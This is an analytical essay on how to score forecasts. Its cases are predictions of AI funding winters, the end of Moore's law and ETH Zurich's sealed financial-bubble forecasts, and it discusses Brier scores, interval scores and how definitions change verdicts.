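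The most widely read warning was a blog post that the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published on May 28, 2018. *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) argued that the story told about deep learning, the method behind the new boom, was starting to break down, most visibly in self-driving cars. As one odd piece of evidence, he counted the Twitter posts of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and found that they had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in early 2018. In VentureBeat's reprint, *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he compared an AI winter to a stock market crash. He thought it was "almost certain" to come at some point, perhaps "sooner rather than later", but that nobody could tell exactly when. He had no idea how deep it would be.

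Piekniewski then made the claim harder to refute. In *AI winter addendum* (2018), published nine days later, he explained that he had said the hype was cracking, not that it was fading. In a review that October, *AI winter* (2018), he called hype a lagging indicator and expected the bubble to take a while to deflate. If so, a sold-out conference was no evidence against him. The review made one claim that anyone could check, that AI had still not solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge in general. Within days he had to add that OpenAI had done so.

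He was largely right about the delays to self-driving cars, but investors still put more than $12 billion into companies developing them in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade. ChatGPT and 2026's record venture investment in AI both came after his post. A generous reading of "perhaps sooner" is a 50% chance that the boom would end within five years. At a constant hazard rate, the boom would then have had a 31% chance of lasting until December 2026, so the forecast looks poor but isn't refuted.

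Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) appeared about three months after Piekniewski's post and cited him as a critic who thought deep learning had slowed. The two warnings relied on much of the same evidence, so a scorer should not treat them as independent.

The count should also include forecasts that no winter is coming. In 2019 *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the education company that Ng founded, found "little sign of impending winter" despite heavy losses at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. That forecast has been right so far, although it also had no deadline.

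In early 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that AI was in a classic bubble and that another winter was coming. He wrote that systems were too unreliable for the most valuable work and that available computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold. He also thought the products would earn too little, since answering a question with ChatGPT cost three to five times as much as a web search. Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance and noted that he would lose his job in a winter, published a reply in late March. He expected the cost gap with web search to close within three to six years as chips became cheaper. He also pointed to self-driving cars as a technology that had badly disappointed people without losing its funding.

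Neither man's forecast has been settled. Investment has grown enormously since the thread, which counts against Eden, but his argument included no start date for the winter.

### Why scoring only the winters rewards the alarmist

Suppose a winter begins in two of 20 years. Every January, four forecasters each state the probability that one will begin that year. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

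| Forecaster | Only the 2 winter years | Only the 18 other years | All 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 95% every year | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Says 40% in five risky years, including both winters, and 2% otherwise | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Says 10% every year | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Says 0% every year | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

When people ask after a winter who saw it coming, they are using the first column of scores, and a forecaster who always predicts winter wins easily. During a boom, critics of the pessimists use the second column, and a forecaster who always denies that winter is coming wins. The last column is the only one that measures whether a forecaster could tell risky years from safe ones.

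Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the "forecaster's dilemma" in a paper of that name. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, and careful forecasters look incompetent. The formal reason is that counting some outcomes more heavily than others turns a proper scoring rule into an improper one. Suppose a scorer multiplies the Brier score by a in winter years and by b in all other years. A forecaster who believes the chance of winter is q and says p expects a score of

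a × q(1 − p)² + b × (1 − q)p²

which is lowest at

p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

If a and b are equal, the best report is q, the forecaster's real belief. If winters count ten times as much as other years, a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 53%. If only winters count, b is zero and the best report is 100%, however unlikely the forecaster thinks a winter is. Lerch and colleagues, using an earlier proof by Gneiting and Ranjan, show that the best report is always the forecaster's true probabilities multiplied by the scorer's weights and rescaled to add up to one.

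"Forecaster's Dilemma: Extreme Events and Forecast Evaluation" also reports a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger amount of random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another, the "extremist", knew it too but always added 2.5, a huge exaggeration on this scale. Over all outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. When the predictable part was large compared with the noise, the honest forecaster did better even on the extreme outcomes. Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is therefore most misleading when events are hard to predict, as the start of an AI winter surely is.

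A scorer can avoid the problem by collecting every warning and counting how many came true, instead of collecting every winter and looking for someone who warned of it. But forecasters can still game this method if they know the cutoff for what counts as a warning. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only when one of them forecasts at least 20 millimeters. The people running that system can avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9. Similarly, a pundit who knows that only forecasts above 50% get checked can always say 49%.

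An investor may care mostly about extreme years. Both papers describe proper scores for this purpose. These scores keep every case in the test but give more weight to the probabilities of the outcomes that matter, such as funding falling by more than half. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one such score ranked the honest forecaster first again, with 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575 (lower is better).

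### When a correct call is a bad sign

A correct extreme forecast can be evidence against the forecaster's skill. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derives this from a model of forecasting and reports consistent results from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to the signals they receive are more likely to make extreme calls, so they are overrepresented among the people who get an extreme event right.

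In an invented example, 80 of 100 forecasters are cautious and 20 are excitable. The cautious ones predict a winter in 20% of the years when one starts and in 3% of other years, while the excitable ones predict one in 70% and 50% of those years. When a winter starts, 16 cautious and 14 excitable forecasters have predicted it, so excitable forecasters are 20% of the group but 47% of those who were right. If winters start in one year in ten, a cautious forecaster's warning comes true 43% of the time and an excitable one's only 13%. The forecasters who missed the winter are mostly cautious, so on average their next warning deserves more attention than the next warning from those who predicted it.

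The result depends on how hard winters are to predict. If cautious forecasters could spot 80% of them, 64 would have been right alongside the 14 excitable ones, and a correct call would be a sign of good judgment. Denrell and Fang claim that extreme outcomes in business and finance are usually harder to predict than that. Their field evidence is weaker than their model. A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that the published forecasts covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005. This is a reasonable objection to the size of the effect, but the model's logic does not depend on those three years.

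In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Harvard Business Review, 2013), Denrell notes that an entrepreneur's impressive success could be one hit among many failures. The same could be true of a correct forecast, so we need to look up the forecaster's other forecasts. The panel transcript includes one of Schank's. He recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He admitted in 1984 that he hadn't. His known record on AI's prospects therefore contains one forecast that was much too optimistic and one that correctly predicted a coming disappointment. Two forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck.

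### Two definitions of an AI winter

People do not agree on what an AI winter is, though all these judgments assume they do. Historians usually date the two main winters from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to some point between 1993 and 2000. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that the first one happened, at least as a broad decline. Membership of the main American professional group for AI almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500, although large laboratories were losing funding.

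On June 18, 2018, three weeks after Piekniewski's post, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question by Anthony (2018) that called for a numerical forecast of an "AI winter index" at the end of 2021. Seventy-nine users made forecasts before the question closed at the start of 2021, a year before the forecast date. The community's forecast was −0.632. Metaculus posted the result, −0.5, in February 2022.

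The forecasts were easy to score because the question asked for an index value, and the community was off by 0.132. But that value doesn't show whether there was an AI winter unless someone decided in advance which values would count as one. One resolved question also can't show whether an error of 0.132 is good, because that depends on how much the index usually moves.

Grunewald's reply to Eden used a simpler definition, counting an AI winter for scoring purposes as a drawdown of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. Of the people discussed here who have argued about AI winters, only he stated an event, a deadline and a probability together. He didn't say who would judge the outcome, which matters because counts of AI investment vary. Some cover only venture capital, while others include what large companies spend on their own data centers.

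From late March 2023 to the start of 2030 is a little under seven years. Taking seven for simplicity, a constant yearly hazard rate h must satisfy

(1 − h)⁷ = 0.95

which gives h = 0.73%, or about one chance in 137 each year. That is low compared with history. If AI began as a field in 1956 and had two winters of about six years each, it had spent roughly 55 years outside winter by 2023, and two winters began in that time. The base rate is 3.6% a year, or about 23% over seven years. If Haigh is right and only the second winter counts, the years of the supposed first winter were ordinary years too. One winter in roughly 61 years gives 1.6% a year, or about 11% over seven years. Grunewald knew the history but thought it a weak guide, because earlier systems had failed to produce formidable results and current ones were already useful to millions of people.

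The 3.7 years since then are weak evidence about who was right. The chance of getting this far without a winter was 97% at Grunewald's hazard rate of 0.73% a year, and 87% at the historical rate of 3.6%. The quiet years fit Grunewald's forecast only about 1.1 times as well as they fit the base rate, so anyone who preferred the base rate in 2023 has little reason to give it up. Even if Eden meant a 50% chance of a winter by 2030, the boom would still have had a 69% chance of lasting this long.

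Grunewald's Brier score would be 0.90 if a winter arrived before 2030 and 0.0025 if it did not. The definition could give strange results because it uses a drawdown, which is a fall from a peak. If yearly investment rose from $100 billion to $400 billion and then dropped to $190 billion, that would count as a winter, even though the field would still be getting nearly twice as much money as at the start.

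## Forecasts that Moore's law would end: how definitions change the score

A capability slowdown is harder to define than a funding winter, because a technology improves on many measures at once and they rarely slow down together. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, now usually given as every two years. Most of these components are transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Engineers have forecast the end of the law for decades, and many of their forecasts were right by some measure.

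The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives Moore's 1965 forecast as growth from 50 or 60 components per chip to 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. In 1975 Moore himself changed the rate, expecting it to slow to one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, so anyone who forecast in 1970 that the yearly doubling would soon end was right. Mollick (2006) found another version in the press, that chip performance doubles every 18 months. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* attributes this version to Moore's colleague David House. Moore's original wording also included cost, since he was counting the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component.

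### Who forecast the end, and which limit they had in mind

According to Mind Matters (2020), an Intel researcher warned in 1999 that making transistors smaller than 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) by 2005 faced physical problems with "no known solutions", including electrons straying where they shouldn't. Intel was selling chips of the 90-nanometer generation by 2004. In 2005 Moore thought the fundamental limit, the size of atoms, was 10 to 20 years away. By 2012, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, even optimists like him thought trouble might come in about a decade.

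*Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross's survey for The Economist in March 2016, quoted the chip analyst Linley Gwennap, who thought the law was already over "from an economic standpoint". A leading chip factory cost about $7 billion, and another analyst expected that to pass $16 billion within a few chip generations. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM thought new designs and materials might keep the law going for another five or six years. The supercomputing expert Marc Snir said the industry's official roadmap, a joint forecast by chipmakers, had been too optimistic for a decade. The edition published in 2016 forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021, because shrinking them further would no longer pay.

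Other people denied that the end was near, and many of them worked for Intel. In 2008 Intel's Pat Gelsinger forecast that the trend would continue through 2029. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, presented the company's case for a way forward at a conference of chip engineers. Daniel Fleetwood, an engineering professor with no such stake in the answer, told Vanderbilt University (2015) that headlines about the law's death left out the fact that its pace had already changed once, 10 to 15 years after Moore first described it. Future Timeline reports that in the 2020s Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, was still calling the law "alive and well" while Nvidia's Jensen Huang was calling it dead.

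Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked to Cross that the number of people predicting the law's death doubles every two years. The joke was probably not new, since McLellan (2016) wrote in *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law* that he had forgotten it until he read it in *The Economist*. If the number of forecasts literally doubled every two years, about seven in eight of all the forecasts ever made would come from the last six years. Whenever the law ended, most forecasts of its end would therefore be recent, and they would look well timed even if none of the forecasters knew anything about chips.

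### Five measures of the same law

Scoring these forecasts requires a rule for when a measure has stopped following the law. In the next table, the trend has ended if the measure's doubling time is more than four years, twice the usual period, over a stretch of at least five years. For cost, the table uses halving time instead.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Later trend | Trend ended |
|---|---|---|---|
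| Transistors per chip | Doubled every 2.0 years, 1971–2014 | Doubled every 2.1 years, 2016–2024 | Not yet |
| Transistor density | Doubled every 1.7 years, 2016–2020 | Rose about 35% in total, 2020–2025 | 2020 |
| Cost per transistor | Halved about every two years from 1960 | About flat, by one estimate | About 2012 |
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.7 years, 1971–2004 | Rose 63% in total, 2004–2024 | 2004 |
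| Single-thread performance | Rose 52% a year, 1986–2003 | Rose 12% a year, 2011–2015, then 3.5% a year to 2018 | 2011 |

The earlier figure in the first row compares Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, with a 2014 Intel chip that had more than 5 billion. The later figure compares Nvidia's largest data-center processors, which went from 15.3 billion transistors in 2016 to 208 billion in 2024. The density figures come from Apple's chips, which have usually been among the first made with each new manufacturing process. The density of its iPhone chips rose from about 26 million transistors per square millimeter in 2016 to about 134 million in 2020. Since then, the density of the densest chips has risen by only about a third. Even if the 2-nanometer generation adds another 20%, the pace since 2020 will be slower than one doubling every eight years.

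Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stalled because shrinking a transistor no longer made it more energy-efficient, so faster chips overheated. Grunewald, in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), remarks that some traditionalists would date the end of Moore's law to the end of those efficiency gains, around 2005. Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor does one task that it can't split up, continued to improve. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, it grew 23% a year between 2003 and 2011, which was slower than before but fast enough to double in 3.3 years.

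Cost is the hardest of the five to measure, because chipmakers rarely publish what a transistor costs them. Kressel, in an essay for the OECD, compares $1 for one transistor in 1960 with less than $3 for a chip with a billion of them today. That is a halving about every two years, but a 60-year average can hide a recent stop. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google estimated that the cost of a fixed number of logic gates had been about flat since the 28-nanometer generation of around 2012. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* also finds the law stagnant once cost is included, although the number of transistors per chip has kept pace with it.

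### How the verdicts change

In the next table, a forecast is right if the measure stopped following the law in the period the forecaster named. "Ended earlier" means the trend was over before that period began. Gwennap claimed the law had already ended, so any trend that was over by 2016 counts in his favor.

| Forecast | Transistors per chip | Density | Cost per transistor | Clock speed | Single-thread performance |
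|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel researcher, 1999: blocked by 2005 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Moore, 2005: limit between 2015 and 2025 | Wrong | Right | Ended earlier | Ended earlier | Ended earlier |
| Gelsinger, 2008: continues through 2029 | Right so far | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gwennap, 2016: already over | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Yeric, 2016: five or six more years | Wrong | Right to within two years | Ended earlier | Ended earlier | Ended earlier |

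Every forecast in the table is right on at least one measure and wrong on another. The people who predicted an end do worst on transistors per chip, the measure closest to the popular wording of the law. Gelsinger, who denied that an end was coming, does well only on that measure.

Some of this credit is undeserved. The 1999 warning was about making transistors smaller, which the industry went on doing, so its right answer on clock speed was partly luck. But the kind of stray current that worried the researcher wastes power and heats the chip, and heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Gwennap deserves the most credit for definition because he said which sense of the law he meant, so a scorer should use only the cost column for his forecast. He was right if Shah's estimate is correct.

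Gelsinger's forecast was about a sixth measure, computing power per dollar, which he expected to keep doubling about every 18 months. Grunewald cites a 2022 estimate that computing power per dollar for AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, which is slower than Gelsinger expected but far from an end to growth.

### The Metaculus question

At the end of 2019, the Metaculus community gave a 58% chance that Moore's law would end by 2025. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that a community prediction is the median of the users' probabilities, with more weight on recent ones, so 58% is not the share of users who expected an end.

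The question's headline names 2025, but the criterion Grunewald quotes compares the processor in the newest iPhone on January 1, 2030 with the one in the newest iPhone on January 1, 2025. The question resolves "yes" if their transistors belong to the same generation. It therefore can't resolve until 2030, and anyone who reports that the forecast failed in 2025 is scoring the headline instead of the criterion.

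The question will almost certainly resolve "no". The newest iPhones in January 2025 had 3-nanometer chips, and PhoneArena reported that Apple would move to 2 nanometers with the 2026 models. MacRumors (2026) expects 1.4-nanometer chips in 2028. A "no" would give the 58% forecast a Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, but this is only one forecast. Grunewald thought in March 2023 that nobody should still give "yes" more than a few percent, though he had seen three more years of chips than the forecasters had.

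The criterion is very demanding, because Apple would have to go five years without adopting a new generation, however small the improvement. If the question had compared January 2021 with January 2026 instead, the answer would have been "no end", because the iPhone went from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer chips in that time. Yet density rose by only about a third, and the rule used in the tables counts the same five years as an end. A forecaster who expected a severe slowdown in density could have been right about the technology and still lost points on this question.

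"Generation" is also less precise than it sounds, because the nanometer figures in process names no longer match any dimension of the transistor. Apple stayed with essentially the same process for a new iPhone chip, which SemiAnalysis called "completely unprecedented". The manufacturer, TSMC, sold the newer version of the process as N4 but reported its revenue together with that of N5. Whether this counts as a new generation therefore depends on whether a judge goes by the names or the revenue reports.

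Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve a process with a density of greater ...* (2023) sets the threshold at 150 million transistors per square millimeter by 2027, and its 24 forecasters gave that a 72% chance. A numeric threshold leaves less to argue about, but the judge still has to choose between the density a manufacturer advertises and the average over a finished chip, which is usually lower. For example, the advertised density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process was above 150 million, but the average for Apple's 2020 chip, which used that process, was below it.

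### A slowdown or a sudden end

*The Death of Moore's Law* (2016), a blog post, discusses whether the law will taper off slowly or crash, and whether the industry might retreat because the most advanced chips cost too much to find buyers. The Economist's *The future of computing*, published the same year, predicted slower progress but no sudden stall, and cited Intel's figure for the new pace, a doubling of computing power every 2.5 years.

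The difference between the two is large enough to settle most arguments about whether the law is "dead":

| Time to double | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 32-fold |
| 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| 4 years | 5.7-fold |
| No further doubling | None |

If chips double every 2.5 years, as Intel's figure implies, a buyer gets 16 times as much after a decade, which is half what the old trend would have given. The same result can support a pessimistic or an optimistic reading. McLellan expected something closer to the bottom row. He compared chips with airliners, whose basic performance has changed little since the Boeing 747, although their electronics and fuel efficiency have improved.

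If Moore's law ends suddenly, new generations stop arriving and everyone can see the date. A gradual slowdown has no end date until somebody chooses a rule for setting one, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown is better off forecasting the quantity itself. Gelsinger did this when he forecast a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, when the largest had about 100 billion. Tenfold growth in seven years requires a doubling every 2.1 years. But Gelsinger has also said that doubling now takes closer to three years, which would produce only about 500 billion by 2030. A scorer can see that the two statements are inconsistent without waiting for the result.

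### Baseline, threshold and minimum duration

A forecaster who predicts a slowdown rather than an end has to set a baseline, a threshold and a minimum duration beforehand. The baseline is the trend the measure would have followed without a slowdown, the threshold is how far below that trend it must fall, and the minimum duration is how long it must stay there, so that one late product doesn't count. Claims that AI models are improving more slowly need the same three definitions.

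Nvidia's data-center processors show how much each choice matters. The 208 billion transistors of the 2024 model are spread over two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting a single piece of silicon, the largest had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, 54.2 billion in 2020 and 104 billion in 2024. Start with a two-year baseline, a threshold of 1.5 times the baseline's doubling time and a minimum duration of eight years, then change one at a time:

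| Rule | Slowdown if doubling takes longer than | Measured doubling time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 3 years | 2.9 years | No slowdown |
| Baseline of 18 months | 2.25 years | 2.9 years | Slowdown |
| Threshold of 1.25 times | 2.5 years | 2.9 years | Slowdown |
| Minimum duration of four years | 3 years | 4.3 years (2020–2024) | Slowdown |

All four rules are reasonable, and a scorer who chose among them after seeing the data could reach either verdict. The definition of a chip matters even more. If the whole package counts as one chip, the doubling time is 2.1 years over either period, and there is no slowdown under any of the four rules.

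If the minimum duration is short, a scorer can also mistake a pause for a trend. In 2016 Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told MIT Technology Review that the world's top supercomputers had seen "a kind of stagnation" for three years. The fastest machine had held first place since June 2013, but in June 2016 a Chinese computer almost three times as fast replaced it. Simon was still right that something had changed, because the speed of the top machine doubled about every year from 1993 to 2013 and about every two years from 2013 to 2024. That is half the supercomputers' earlier pace, but it matches the pace that Moore's law predicts.

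## The ETH Zurich bubble forecasts: scoring a predicted time window

Most people who forecast the end of Moore's law named a year or a rough period. In 2009 a group at ETH Zurich led by Didier Sornette, a professor of entrepreneurial risks, began forecasting when financial bubbles would end. Each forecast gave two dates and the probability that the bubble would end between them. The forecasts covered share indexes, bonds, currencies and commodities. A claim that the AI boom will probably end between March and September has the same form and needs the same kind of score.

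In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) set out to test whether researchers can recognize a bubble before it ends, and whether their probability windows can contain its end date more reliably than chance.

### How the group sealed its forecasts

The group wrote each forecast in a document and kept it private. It then ran the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of letters and numbers. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The group posted the strings in a public archive of scientific papers, which stamped them with the date, and announced the day it would release the files. On that day, any reader could recompute the strings to confirm that nobody had altered the forecasts.

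Sealing prevents a forecaster from rewriting a forecast or quietly dropping a failed one, since the posted strings show how many forecasts there are. It also prevents the main abuse of back tests, which is adjusting a method until it fits past prices. The group kept the forecasts secret because of concerns about liability, ethics and speculation. Secrecy also avoids the problem with Greenspan's speech, that a public warning can change the event it is about.

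But someone could seal ten forecasts in ten places and open only the one that came true. The group said it had no other outlet for its forecasts, and readers have to take its word for that. The choice of assets is a bigger problem. Each week the group scanned thousands of price series and picked a few that showed the strongest signs of a bubble. It made no forecasts for the rest, so readers can't tell from the record how many bubbles ended undetected.

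Sealing a forecast prevents later changes to it, but not to the rules for judging it. Sornette and colleagues admitted that they would have liked to define success precisely beforehand, but they left this for later work. The forecasters therefore chose the measures and judged their own forecasts after seeing the prices.

### The model behind the windows

In ordinary exponential growth, a price rises by the same percentage every month. Sornette's group argues that in a bubble investors imitate each other, so a rising price attracts buyers who make it rise faster still, and the percentage itself grows. Growth of this kind can't continue past a certain date, which the group calls the critical time. On the way there, bouts of selling interrupt the rise, and these swings come closer together as the critical time approaches. The group calls the combined pattern a log-periodic power law:

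ln P = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P and t | The price and the date |
| T | The critical time, the most likely date for the bubble to end |
| A | The logarithm of the price expected at T |
| B | The size of the accelerating rise; negative in a bubble, because the price is still below its final level |
| m | How sharply growth accelerates; between 0 and 1 |
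| C | The size of the swings |
| ω | How quickly the swings shorten |
| φ | A shift in the timing of the swings |

If m is 0.7, the underlying growth rate doubles as the time remaining falls from 300 days to 30. If ω is 10, each swing lasts about 53% as long as the one before, so a swing of 140 days is followed by swings of about 75, 40 and 21 days. Growth would slow down if m were above 1. The price would become infinite at T if m were negative.

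*Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) explains why investors would hold an asset they know to be in a bubble. In the model, the hazard rate of a crash rises as T approaches, and faster growth compensates investors for the increasing risk. The total chance of a crash before T stays below 100%, so a bubble can also end in a plateau or a slow decline. T is therefore the end of the rapid growth and not necessarily the date of a crash.

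To produce a window, the group cut each price series into many overlapping stretches, fitted the equation to each one and kept the plausible fits. It then made ten artificial copies of the data from the fitting errors and fitted those too. Every fit gave a value of T. The 90% window runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these values, and the 60% window runs from the 20th to the 80th. These percentages are shares of fits, so they are accurate probabilities only if prices follow the equation.

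In the 2011 paper, Sornette and colleagues tested the fitting on artificial prices. They generated 240 days of data from the equation, added heavy random noise and set the true end at day 300. Over 200 such series, the average estimate was day 296, with a typical error of about 20 days. So the method can find the end of a bubble that follows the equation, but this test doesn't show whether real bubbles follow it.

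### The first four forecasts

The group sealed three forecasts on November 2, 2009, added cotton on December 23 and opened all four on May 3, 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa, the main index of Brazilian shares | Oct 27 – Nov 29, 2009 | Oct 19 – Dec 17, 2009 | Growth stopped inside the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after it closed | Success |
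| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | Oct 27, 2009 – Jan 16, 2010 | Oct 11, 2009 – Feb 9, 2010 | Growth had slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year in August and September 2009; the largest later fall was 0.7% | There had been a bubble, but it ended just before the forecast |
| Gold | Nov 5, 2009 – Feb 25, 2010 | Oct 13, 2009 – Sep 7, 2010 | A 13% fall in 68 days, then a plateau | Success |
| Cotton futures | Dec 31, 2009 – Mar 16, 2010 | Dec 5, 2009 – Apr 9, 2010 | A 12% fall in 32 days, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

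All four 90% windows opened 14 to 22 days before the group sealed the forecasts, so each forecast allowed for a bubble that had already ended. That is reasonable, because a change of trend shows up only later, but a window partly in the past is easier to hit. The group also scored the gold forecast four months before its window closed, so the bubble could not yet have outlasted the window.

The group judged the results mainly by three measures: the largest price fall after the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. For Brazil, the growth rate dropped inside the window but the price fall came after it. For cotton, the price fall came inside the window but the growth rate did not change. Brazil therefore counts as a hit by growth rate and a miss by price fall, and cotton is the reverse.

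On May 3 the group announced that gold was no longer in a bubble. That conclusion looked doubtful within days, because the group's next sealed list, dated May 12, included gold priced in Swiss francs as a bubble still in progress.

The bond forecast was the clearest miss and also had the least support. Only 11 of the 619 stretches of bond prices produced a usable fit, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil and 118 of 417 for gold. The group later developed an index of how likely a bubble was, and concluded that the index would have ruled out the bond forecast.

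### The interval score, applied to cotton

Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper scoring rule for windows, called the interval score. Epidemiologists have used it to judge forecasts of Ebola and COVID-19, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020). Write l for the start of the window, u for its end, y for the date on which the event happened and α for the probability left outside the window, which is 0.1 for a 90% window:

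Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (days by which y came before l) + (2/α) × (days by which y came after u)

Lower scores are better. The first term is the window's width, so a forecaster can't do well by naming a 50-year window. The other two terms penalize a miss, adding 20 days to the score for each day the event falls outside a 90% window and 5 days for each day outside a 60% window. These rates make the score proper. Ending a 90% window one day later adds one day to the score, but reduces the penalty by 20 days if the event comes after the window. The extra day is therefore worth adding only if the chance of a late event is more than 1 in 20. Forecasters expect their best score when they leave a 5% chance on each side, as a central 90% window should.

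Cotton's 90% window was 125 days wide. A baseline for judging that score is a naive forecaster who accepts that the bubble will end within six months but has no idea when. This forecaster treats every day from December 23, 2009 to June 23, 2010 as equally likely, which gives a 90% window of 164 days, from January 1 to June 14.

The result depends on when the cotton bubble ended. The group pointed to the 12% fall in the middle of its window, but conceded that the fall was comparable to others in the previous year and that its own newer index showed a bubble still growing. The group suggested it had found a "baby bubble" inside a larger one. In November 2010 it forecast the bubble's end again, with a 60% window of November 12 to 13. November 12 is one of the possible end dates used in the table.

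| When the cotton bubble ended | The group's window | The naive window |
|---|---|---|
| With the 12% fall in early 2010 | 125 | 164 |
| Not yet, as of May 3, 2010 | At least 605 | At least 164 |
| November 12, 2010 | 4,465 | 3,184 |

If the fall in early 2010 was the end, the group beat the naive forecaster by 39 days. If the bubble continued, the group's window closed too soon and the group did worse than the naive forecaster. The middle row is right-censored, so its scores are only lower limits. The group's score in that row was rising by 20 for every further day without an end.

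The comparison also depends on the choice of naive forecaster. One who assumes only that a bubble has a 15% chance of ending each year would need a 90% window running from about four months to more than 18 years after the forecast. The width alone adds about 6,600 days to the penalty, so the group's window scores better even if the bubble ended in November 2010. The penalty for a miss also depends on the window's stated probability. ETH Zurich's news report, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), at one point gives the wider windows a 95% probability instead of 90%, and at 95% each missed day would have added 40 to the penalty instead of 20.

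### Two more rounds

*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010), the second round of forecasts, named seven bubbles and gave windows for four. One of them was the Nasdaq Composite, with a 90% window from May 28 to August 19, 2010. The index had already peaked on April 23, and on November 1, when the group opened its file, it was higher than at any close during the window. The window therefore opened 35 days too late if the April peak counts as the end, but closed too early if the end has to be lasting.

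Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, named 27 bubbles in the third round and predicted time windows for 25 of them. After opening the file in May 2011, they gave each forecast a "somewhat subjective" score of −1, 0 or 1. At least 15 of the 25 windows got a 1 and at least three got a −1.

At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of November 10, 2010, the last day of data. Because the assets fell together, their windows succeeded or failed largely as one forecast, as the dot-com warnings did. They therefore provide less evidence than 25 independent forecasts would. Most of the 90% windows had also opened by November 10.

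The cotton forecast scored a 1 for its November window. The price of cotton then rose again, to a record of more than $2 a pound in March 2011. An outside judge who dated the end of the bubble by its highest price would have said the forecast missed by almost four months.

### Earlier failures and the critics

A published forecast from the model had already failed before the experiment. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou applied a reversed form of the model to the fall in American shares after the dot-com boom. They expected the S&P 500 to recover temporarily before reaching its next broad low in the first half of 2004. In *When Stock Market Models Crash*, LeCompte compares their August 2002 curve with what followed. The curve correctly predicted a rise to around 1,000 by mid-2003, but it predicted a level below 700 for mid-2004, when the index was above 1,100,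 and about 800 for mid-2005, when the index was at 1,200. The index's lowest close came in October 2002, less than two months after the forecast.

Sornette and Zhou published monthly updates on their forecast. In May 2003, in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, they stood by it and asked readers to judge it over the whole period to summer 2004. In December 2004 they stopped the updates and accepted that their projections for the American market had failed. They blamed their model, which accounted only for herding among investors and left out the Federal Reserve, the dollar and the rest of the economy.

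In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, Zhou and Sornette then added interest rates, exchange rates and volatility to the equation. To their surprise, the best model was a herding equation with none of these factors. They used it to forecast that the S&P 500 would be at about 1,080 at the end of 2005 and 980 at the end of 2006. The index closed those years at 1,248 and 1,418.

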